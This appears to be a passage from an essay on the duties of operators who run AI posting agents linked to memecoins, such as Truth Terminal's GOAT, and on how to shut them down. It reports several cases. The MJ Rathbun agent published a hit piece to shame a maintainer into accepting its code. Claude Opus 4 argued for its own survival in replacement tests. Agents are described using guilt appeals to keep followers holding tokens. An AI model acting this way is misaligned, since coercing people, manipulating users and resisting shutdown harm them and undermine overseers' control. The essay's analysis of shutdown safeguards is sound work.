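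Philosophers also disagree about why an explicit promise binds. The Stanford encyclopedia's survey includes John Rawls's view that a promise-breaker takes unfair advantage of a useful social practice, and David Owens's view that a promise gives someone else authority over what the promisor does. On any of these theories, an operator who promises buyers that the agent will run until the end of 2027 has a duty to run it until then. Scanlon's version has an exception, because he holds that a promise nobody believes creates no obligation. Many memecoin traders don't believe what they read and plan to sell the same day, but it would be strange if their cynicism released an operator from a promise made to get their money.

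### Whether buyers accepted the risk

Operators can reply that everyone knows memecoins are a gamble, so buyers voluntarily assumed the risk. In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), New York's highest court overturned a verdict for a man who had broken his kneecap on the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island that made people fall over. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "the timorous may stay at home," but added that the case would have been different if the dangers had been hidden.

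GOAT's buyers could see that the price might collapse and that one man ran the bot, so they accepted both risks. But if an operator privately decides to stop the bot next week and keeps promoting the token, buyers don't know about that decision and so haven't accepted the risk it creates.

Accepting a risk also counts for less if someone manipulated the person into it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall similarly says that people must be free to refuse a promise, so their acceptance must not be "forced, manipulated, extracted by deception" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

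Manipulation is harder to define. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to give people beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulators themselves regard as faulty. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined it in 2019 as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. If an agent tells a lonely follower, "I'd be so sad if you sold," nothing is hidden, so the request may not meet the 2019 definition. It is manipulation on Noggle's account if the operator wrote or approved the line knowing that the follower had no reason to feel guilty. His account fits this case better, because people can give in to an appeal even when they see exactly what it is for.

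*A Wrong Turn* (2018) criticises American courts for requiring a fraud victim's reliance to be reasonable, which lets a fraudster escape liability by showing that a sensible person would have seen through the lie. The article argues that this violates basic morality, since even a small child knows it is wrong to exploit someone's gullibility. That seems right about lies, but it does not help a buyer who mistook an honest joke for a business plan, because Scanlon's due-care principle protects only reasonable expectations.

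If an agent manipulated holders into buying, they have a stronger claim to get their money back, but the case for more posts is no stronger, because the agent would probably use those posts to manipulate them into staying.

### Four cases

| Case | Did the operator invite people to invest? | Did the operator assure them of future output? | What the operator owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger launches a token about your bot | No | No | Not to mislead buyers |
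| Your bot endorses that token | Yes | Usually not | Care, notice, and compensation if the endorsement misled people |
| You sell the token and promise years of posts | Yes | Yes | The posts, unless holders consent or there is a serious reason to stop |
| You cancel a television series | Yes, to invest time | Usually not | Whatever viewers have already paid for |

Peter Steinberger disowned the CLAWD token. Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* reports that he called any project claiming his involvement a scam and said he would accept no fees. His statement probably caused part of the crash that followed, and he could have foreseen that. He was still right to speak, because his silence would have left new buyers falsely believing he was involved. If foreseeable losses were enough to create a duty to protect holders, he would have had to keep quiet. His position would have been different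 if he had accepted the fees and let people keep thinking he was involved.

An operator whose bot endorses a stranger's token has invited people to buy it. Truth Terminal vowed to keep writing about Goatseus Maximus until it became real. Taken literally, that vow expired the day someone launched the coin. Ayrey does not seem to have assured buyers that the posts would continue for any particular time, so the fidelity principle does not apply to him. But he approved the endorsement and owned some GOAT, which gave him a duty to take care over what the bot led buyers to expect. He would also owe holders notice before stopping the posts. Their claim weakens with time, since people who bought in October 2024 hoping for more posts were still getting dozens a day a year later.

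An operator who sells the token and promises years of posts meets all of Scanlon's conditions. Buyers want the assurance, the operator gives it to attract their money, and each side knows what the other is doing. Getting bored does not excuse the operator from continuing, since it is not among the special justifications that Scanlon recognises. Lewinsohn lists these as immoral promises, emergencies, threats, paternalistic cases and cases of permission, and considers adding a dramatic change that nobody foresaw.

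Even then, the operator's duty is to keep posting, not to maintain the token's price. Schwartz (2024) describes how Haliey Welch, famous on TikTok for a catchphrase, launched a memecoin called HAWK and presented it as a way to connect with her fans. Its market value reached nearly $500 million and soon fell by more than 95 per cent. Buyers may have had good complaints about the launch, but a promise of three more years of videos would have done little to help them.

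The case is harder when the agent makes the promise and the operator never reads it. The fidelity principle applies only when someone deliberately gives an assurance, so a careless operator would owe buyers a warning or compensation, not years of posts. This seems to reward operators for not checking what their agents say. But operators who tell an agent to sell tokens by saying whatever works shouldn't be excused, because they have deliberately arranged for buyers to receive assurances.

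Television companies encourage people to follow a series but have very little duty to continue it. Netflix cancelled the science-fiction series *Sense8* in June 2017, after a second season that ended on a cliffhanger. Fans campaigned against the decision, and within weeks Netflix agreed to make a feature-length finale, which it released in 2018. Viewers had spent many hours on the story with Netflix's encouragement, but they had seen the episodes they paid for and knew that broadcasters often cancel series. Making the finale was generous, and Netflix would have been obliged to do it only if it had promised an ending or taken money for one.

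If Netflix was free to cancel *Sense8*, then attachment and foreseeable disappointment alone cannot create a duty to continue. The finale helped viewers because they wanted to know how the story ended. A well-written last post would do little for token holders, who need other people to keep buying.

### Competing claims

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, rejected the code, and the agent published an article attacking him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment".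 Shambaugh's follow-up post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, says the operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the article. Sysdig's *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun* questions whether this person was the operator and reports that the agent has since shut down.

This agent attracted a token too. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a commenter on the agent's GitHub page claimed that about $57,000 in crypto was waiting for it as a "tribute" and urged it to collect. Nothing suggests that the money affected the operator's decisions. Suppose, though, that the operator had invited people to buy the token and promised them a year of posts. Shambaugh's claim would still come first, because he had accepted no risk and stood to gain nothing. If the operator could keep the promise only by continuing to harm someone, the promise would fall under Scanlon's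 exception for immoral promises. If the operator could correct the agent's behaviour, the promise would still hold, and the operator should correct the agent rather than stop it. Holders might have a claim to compensation in either case.

Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time, so having many holders with small losses does not create a strong reason to tolerate damage to one man's reputation. If 100,000 people would each lose $30, the total is $3 million, but each person still has only a small complaint. The typical wallet lost about $30 in the worst of the 11 projects that Jay Yu and colleagues studied. Many philosophers think Scanlon gives too little weight to numbers, but his method suits this case, where one person bears a serious harm and most of the others bear trivial ones. A holder who has lost their savings also has a serious complaint, but paying that person directly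 would help more than continuing to run an agent for everyone.

Future buyers could object to any duty to keep promoting a token. If the agent kept promoting it for another year, whatever current holders recovered would come from newcomers. The newcomers would then own the tokens and could demand another year for the same reason. The operator could satisfy each group only by drawing in the next, and the last group would bear the loss. Newcomers could reasonably reject a principle that required this. Their objection is weaker if the agent keeps posting without promoting the token and everyone knows when it will stop.

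The operator's freedom to quit matters most when the operator made no promise to continue. The fidelity principle releases someone only if the other person consents, and Ayrey could never get consent from all of GOAT's many holders, some of whom have surely forgotten that they own it. An operator who sold tokens with a three-year promise chose that burden and knew its length. But if the same rule applied to Ayrey, who reviews what the bot posts, approving one endorsement would oblige him to keep the bot posting for life. Lewinsohn suggests that people's interest in giving sincere assurances without being bound by them might be enough to defeat such a rule. That interest doesn't excuse quitting without notice, because giving notice usually burdens the operator very little.

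The agent's own interests add little to the holders' case. Truth Terminal's remark about not wanting to be deleted is weak evidence that it has interests. If it does, Ayrey would owe something to the bot, not to people who own GOAT. He could also respect a wish to keep existing by running the model privately, which would not help holders.

### People who buy because stopping has become costly

A duty to continue based on holders' potential losses would encourage some people to buy more tokens, which would increase those losses. Once a token has many holders, a trader may reason that the operator can't decently stop, so the token is safe to buy. The purchase adds to the losses a shutdown would cause, which strengthens the supposed duty and makes the token look safer. Suppose buyers put in $200,000 because of an operator's promise, and later traders put in $800,000 because they thought the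 operator could no longer decently stop. If the duty were proportional to the total at stake, the later traders would have made it five times as strong without the operator doing anything.

Critics have found similar circular reasoning in Scanlon's theory. Van Roojen, in *Scanlon’s Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, sets out the version by Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace. A person who hears a promise expects the speaker to keep it because breaking it would be wrong, but on Scanlon's account breaking it is wrong only if the person already has that expectation. Van Roojen answers that the expectation and the obligation can begin together if both people understand what is happening. As Thomsen explains it, Scanlon himself answers that declaring an intention one doesn't have is already wrong, so a promise gives the listener a reason to believe the speaker before the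 duty to perform arises.

Both answers depend on something the speaker did. They support the claims of buyers who trusted an operator's promise, but not those of a trader who inferred from other people's losses that the operator had to continue.

American law makes a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* explains that people who sue for fraud must have relied on the truth of what they heard, not just on being able to sue if it was false. Contract law does let people rely on the obligation itself, because the person who made the contract chose to take it on. Similarly, an operator who promised a year of posts cannot object when buyers count on that duty, but one who only endorsed a token never offered buyers such a duty.

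Blockchain records don't show why anyone bought a token, so an operator who compensates holders will pay some opportunists. The operator can limit this by covering only losses caused by the agent stopping, and only on tokens bought before a public notice that it would stop. Traders would then gain nothing by buying after the notice. People who bought earlier would still have free insurance against a shutdown. That is fair if the operator sold them the tokens with a promise to keep the agent running, but not if a stranger did.

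## Ways to stop an agent and limit the harm to holders

Announcing an agent's end date in advance is a poor way to give token holders time to prepare. Suppose a token pays nothing and will be worthless after its agent's last post, and the operator announces on 1 December that this post will appear on 31 December. Nobody should buy the token on 31 December, because nobody will want it the next day. Anyone who buys on 30 December needs a buyer on the 31st, so nobody should buy on the 30th either. The same reasoning rules out every earlier day, so the price falls to zero as soon as the announcement appears.

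Economists call this backward induction, and it applies to money too, since people accept a banknote only because they expect someone else to accept it later. Davis, Korenok and colleagues (2019) point out in *Playing with Money* that laboratory experiments on money must end, so by this logic nobody in them should accept money. They designed games with a fixed end in which accepting money can still be rational. Jiang, Norman and colleagues found in *Is Money Essential?* that money significantly improved the results of such games when theory allowed it to have value, but not otherwise, so players behaved roughly as backward induction predicts.

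The argument assumes that everyone knows the date, believes it, and knows that everyone else does too. It also assumes that people buy only to resell and that the token will be worthless after the last post. If collectors will pay a cent for a souvenir of the agent, the price should fall to about a cent. Hope that the agent will return can also support the price, as it probably did for BOB.

Traders may also disagree about what the others know. Brunnermeier (2008), in *Bubbles*, describes models in which a bubble survives because some investors don't know that others have spotted it, or because investors agree to disagree. *Rational Finite Bubbles*, by Allen and Gorton, gives an example of an asset with a limited life that trades above its fundamental value, although the traders are rational and have limited wealth. A trader might buy a doomed token hoping to sell it to someone who missed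 the announcement.

People also reason backward less thoroughly than the theory requires. In a 1988 experiment, Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams let people trade an asset that paid dividends for a fixed number of rounds and then expired. Everyone knew the schedule, yet prices often climbed far above the value of the remaining dividends and crashed shortly before the end. A real token would therefore probably fall sharply on the announcement, but not to zero. ELIZAOS still had a market capitalisation of about $2 million after its founder declared it dead.

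Giving notice therefore makes the loss come sooner but does not remove it. In the earlier example, newcomers would have spent $2 million on a token over the following year. Two months' notice would save them about $330,000, which would otherwise have gone to current holders.

An operator could avoid a known last day by stopping the agent at random. Each month, for example, the agent might stop if the hash of a future block, agreed in advance, fell in a range with a one-in-twenty chance. The stopping-risk formula would then apply, and the operator could not sell just before the stop because nobody would know the date. But people holding the token when the agent stopped would lose just as much.

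### Disclosure at launch

An operator can easily state at launch that the agent may stop, but a warning that general is of no use to traders. A minimum period is more informative. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a date for each of its current AI models before which the company does not expect to retire it, and commits the company to at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. A model can keep running after its listed date. Claude Haiku 4.5's date was 15 October 2026, and it was still running in early December. An agent's operator could similarly promise that it will post until at least the end of 2027, and that there will be two months' notice before it stops after that.

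Notice helps Anthropic's customers more than it would help token holders. Every customer can test a replacement model and switch to it within 60 days, but holders cannot all sell at a good price. Traders might also assume that the agent will probably stop when the minimum period ends, and start selling months earlier.

When a stranger launches a token tied to an agent, the operator has no chance to warn the first buyers. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Creator* (2024) reports that GOAT had already reached $150 million when Andy Ayrey explained that Truth Terminal was a research project, not a crypto project. The Block reported that he later planned to publish a roadmap, a research paper and an artist's statement to prevent misunderstandings and curb speculation.

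### Barring the operator from trading

A trading ban protects holders by stopping the operator from selling before announcing a shutdown. In the earlier pool example, such a sale took $491,000 from the other holders. Ayrey adopted a voluntary ban in October 2024. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he said that other people had given him his 1.25 million GOAT, that he had given some to friends and AI researchers, and that he had not traded since the excitement began.

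A voluntary ban is hard to enforce because an operator can hold tokens in a wallet that nobody knows about. That operator would still have a financial reason to keep a harmful agent running.

An operator who owns no tokens avoids both problems. One who already has some could give them away, or sell a fixed number each month on a published schedule, regardless of the news. Ayrey said in January 2025 that he would donate his GOAT to Truth Terminal when this became practical, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025). The donation would end his personal stake but increase the bot's.

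### Paying the treasury to holders

A treasury can pay holders when the agent stops. If it holds $2 million and there are 1 billion tokens, it can pay $0.002 per token, which is 2 per cent of a $0.10 price. If the money goes to whoever hands in a token, this sets a floor under the price, because traders would buy any token on sale for less than $0.002 and exchange it for a profit.

People who hear the news late benefit most from the floor. In the earlier example, the pool held $1 million and 10 million tokens, and holders owned the other 990 million. With a treasury, holders would sell to the pool until its price fell to the $0.002 floor, then redeem their remaining tokens from the treasury.

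| Order in which holders sell | Total received without a treasury | Total received with a $2 million treasury |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 million tokens | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Next 80 million | $400,000 | $417,000 |
| Last 900 million | $90,000 | $1,800,000 |
| All 990 million | $990,000 | $2,717,000 |

The operator could instead pay whoever owned tokens just before the announcement. This would compensate people who panicked and sold, but it would not support the price, because later buyers would get nothing. People who keep their tokens on an exchange would also depend on it to pass the money on.

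The floor holds only if the treasury is in dollars or something equally stable and nobody can spend it first. Eliza Labs' treasury had already shrunk before the settlement gave the rest to one group of holders. Giving every token the same amount, under a rule set before any dispute, would have been fairer and left less to sue over.

Some holders will miss any deadline, so a payout should stay open for years or happen automatically. ElizaOS recorded in April 2026 that the period for exchanging old ai16z tokens had closed, with no workaround for people who were late.

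A treasury also changes what holders want. If the token's price falls to $0.001 while the treasury still guarantees $0.002, holders receive twice the market price when the agent stops. This helps offset the pressure to keep a harmful agent running, but it could also lead holders to demand that a harmless one be shut down. A claim on the treasury also makes the token look less like a collectible and more like an investment, so the operator may face stricter rules.

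### Truth Terminal's treasury

On 27 November 2024 Ayrey moved Truth Terminal's tokens to a multi-signature wallet, which releases money only when several people approve. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* (2024) reports that he promised to keep the balances public and make no trades until there was a clear statement on how the wallet would be governed. Requiring several approvals prevents any one person from emptying the wallet, and it should let the treasury continue if that person leaves.

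Vasileva's (2025) *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* reports that by January 2025 the treasury held more than 500 memecoins with a listed value of $43 million. Most could not be sold in any quantity without destroying their price. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard, because promoters sent it tokens so that other traders would notice them. Fans who searched the old conversations between the two copies of Claude found an outline for a coin called SCOOP. Someone created it and sent half the supply to the bot. The listed value of that half fell from more than $7 million one morning to $4.4 million later the same day.

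Half of SCOOP's supply was valued at $4.4 million, which put its market capitalisation at $8.8 million. If SCOOP had traded only in a pool of the kind Pump.fun creates, the pool would have held roughly $180,000. Selling the bot's whole share would have brought in less than that and left other holders with almost nothing.

Ayrey and the bot's finance committee therefore sold Fartcoin privately. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that they completed the sale to an anonymous buyer on 21 January 2025. The buyer agreed not to resell in a way that would affect the market price. Vasileva puts the sale at 15 million tokens, worth about $22 million at the listed price two days later. Fartcoin still fell by more than 16 per cent in the day around the announcement, though another large holder was also swapping Fartcoin for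 GOAT.

A conditional sale is probably the best way to turn a large holding into cash, but it is hard to repeat in a wind-down. The buyer has to believe the token has a future, and few people would believe that if its agent were about to stop. Other holders also cannot easily enforce an anonymous buyer's promise.

The treasury used part of the proceeds to buy more GOAT. This pleased GOAT's holders, but it was a poor way to save for a shutdown, because the treasury would lose value just when it had to pay out. GOAT bought for $1 million on 23 January 2025, at about $0.32 per token, would have been worth about $45,000 in late October 2026.

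The timing also shows the limits of a voluntary rule. According to CoinGape, Ayrey disclosed the sale only afterward, in the same post as the new legal structure. Unless he had already published a statement on governance, the sale came before he met the condition he had set in November. He still disclosed more than most people in his position.

### Handing the persona to a successor

A successor who keeps the agent posting can protect both followers and token holders, which a payout from a small treasury cannot do. The operator needs to transfer the accounts, the model, its memories and the rights to the name. Followers also have to accept the new operator, and they may not, since GOAT's price once halved in a day because of doubts about who was writing the posts.

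Truth Terminal's foundation was set up to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property, with a council of people to act for the bot. Ayrey described this as a kind of guardianship or conservatorship, in which people manage the affairs of someone who cannot do so alone, and as a short-term solution until the bot could become autonomous. Vasileva adds that lawyers were looking for a way to give the bot its assets without leaving Ayrey a huge tax bill on their paper value. In October 2025, Ayrey was still setting up a non-profit to own the assets, so the structure was probably not final.

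The foundation exists to help the bot, and no published account describes GOAT's holders as having a claim on its money. According to ChainCatcher, one of its aims is to protect Truth Terminal from outside interference. That could keep the posts going if Ayrey left, but it could also make a harmful agent harder to stop. A foundation like this should name in its founding documents who can switch the agent off, and should not let the bot's independence or the treasury's value override a decision to do so.

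Eliza's handover worked for the software but failed for the token. According to ElizaOS, when Shaw Walters closed Eliza Labs in April 2026, he promised to continue Eliza as a community project and offered to help staff who had lost their jobs. ElizaOS also recorded that on 23 April a contributor called Odilitime assured the community that the foundation still had money and was responsible for the token. Volunteers joined a steering group to organise marketing and perhaps governance. Less than four months later the treasury was empty, and the community did not have the rights to the name. Walters was starting again with the intellectual property, which he said he owned.

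A trust could hold the name instead. *Terra Community Trust* describes a trust that owns the intellectual property of Terra, the crypto project founded by Do Kwon. The trustees take directions from community proposals. This arrangement prevents a founder from leaving with the brand, but it doesn't supply someone who can write as the character. Token holders who control the trustees might also vote to keep a profitable agent running even if it does harm.

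### A planned ending with an archive

An operator can also end the agent's story with a final series of posts and a permanent public archive. This helps followers most, since they can say goodbye and reread what they liked. It does little for token holders, because reading the archive doesn't require a token.

Anthropic's treatment of its retired models is the most developed precedent. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model again. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences it expresses, but does not promise to act on them. In a trial of this process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users who had become attached to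 particular models, and Anthropic published a guidance page for those users.

Claude Opus 3, whose recorded conversations had helped to create Truth Terminal, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model had asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", so the company gave it a newsletter with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff check the essays and post them without editing. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models.

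The company gives cost as the reason, which grows roughly in line with the number of models it keeps public. Commenters on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* disagreed about whether restarting old models occasionally would be a cheaper compromise. One expected this to cost almost as much as running them all the time. Another replied that serving millions of users is the main expense, so a monthly run would need very little computing.

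If the second commenter is right, a posting agent should be cheap to keep running, because it writes each post once however many people read it. An operator could cut its output to one post a month, which might satisfy many followers, though traders would probably want more.

A drawback of keeping a stopped agent's weights is that it encourages token traders to bet on a revival. An operator who has no plans to restart the agent should say so plainly and promise notice if that changes.

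### Keeping tokens away from the agent

If no token exists, the operator can stop without costing any traders money. Walters reached this conclusion after ELIZAOS collapsed, and vowed never to link another token to Eliza. Le quotes a version of the vow that ends with "maybe". Walters also complained that overwork had damaged his health and that holders ignored the software because the price was falling. His decision may protect future users of Eliza, but it didn't help people who still owned ELIZAOS, since he also ruled out a replacement token.

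An operator cannot prevent a stranger from launching a token about the agent, as Ayrey and Peter Steinberger both found. But an operator can refuse the fees, publish no wallet address and keep the agent from endorsing anything. These steps would have removed much of GOAT's appeal. SCOOP's creator would have had no wallet to send half the supply to, and there would have been no billboard.

These refusals must come early, because once people have bought on the basis of an endorsement, disowning the token causes the loss the operator hoped to avoid. An operator who refuses also gives up income, which could mean the agent shuts down sooner if nothing else pays for it. For a bot that costs a few thousand dollars a year to run, subscriptions or a modest grant should be enough.

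### Emergency stops

All these arrangements require that the agent can safely keep running for a while. If it is doing serious harm, giving notice prolongs that harm. For example, if its scams cost followers $50,000 a day, sixty days' notice would cost them $3 million, about nine times what it would save the newcomers in the earlier example.

Announcing a shutdown in advance might also change how the agent behaves. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means but turned to harmful ones when the scenario left no others. These were artificial tests of a model that has since been retired, so they are weak evidence of how likely a current agent is to do this. But an agent that reads its own feed would learn of an announced shutdown from its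 followers' replies. The operator should remove the agent's access to its wallet and its ability to publish smart contracts before announcing any shutdown, even a planned one.

In an emergency, the operator should stop the agent first and then explain why in one public post, so that nobody can act on the news before others. The treasury should make no payments until the operator knows who has lost money. It helps to write down beforehand what counts as an emergency, because an operator who owns tokens may otherwise find reasons to wait.

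The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut a model down promptly and to describe in detail the conditions under which they would do so, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Until 2027, it would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to shut down only the copies they controlled, so Meta would not have been responsible for stopping Truth Terminal, which Ayrey runs on his own copy of Llama.

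The bill required a developer shutting down a model to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which it defined as systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. A memecoin's price would not qualify. The clause left the decision to the developer and did not require the developer to compensate anyone or consider investors' losses.

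That order of priorities makes sense for a smaller agent too. The operator can stop it immediately and settle compensation later, when there is time to establish who lost what. Compensation should go first to people the agent harmed. Among holders, the strongest claims belong to those who bought after the operator knew of the danger but before the public did, because earlier notice would have stopped them from buying. Blockchain records show when each wallet bought, so the operator can identify most of these purchases.

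Compensating holders can delay a shutdown if the operator pays only when the agent stops. An operator who bears a tenth of the harm and expects to pay holders $1 million will tolerate another $10 million of harm before stopping. The money should therefore go into a separate fund at launch, and the operator should not be able to recover it by keeping the agent running.
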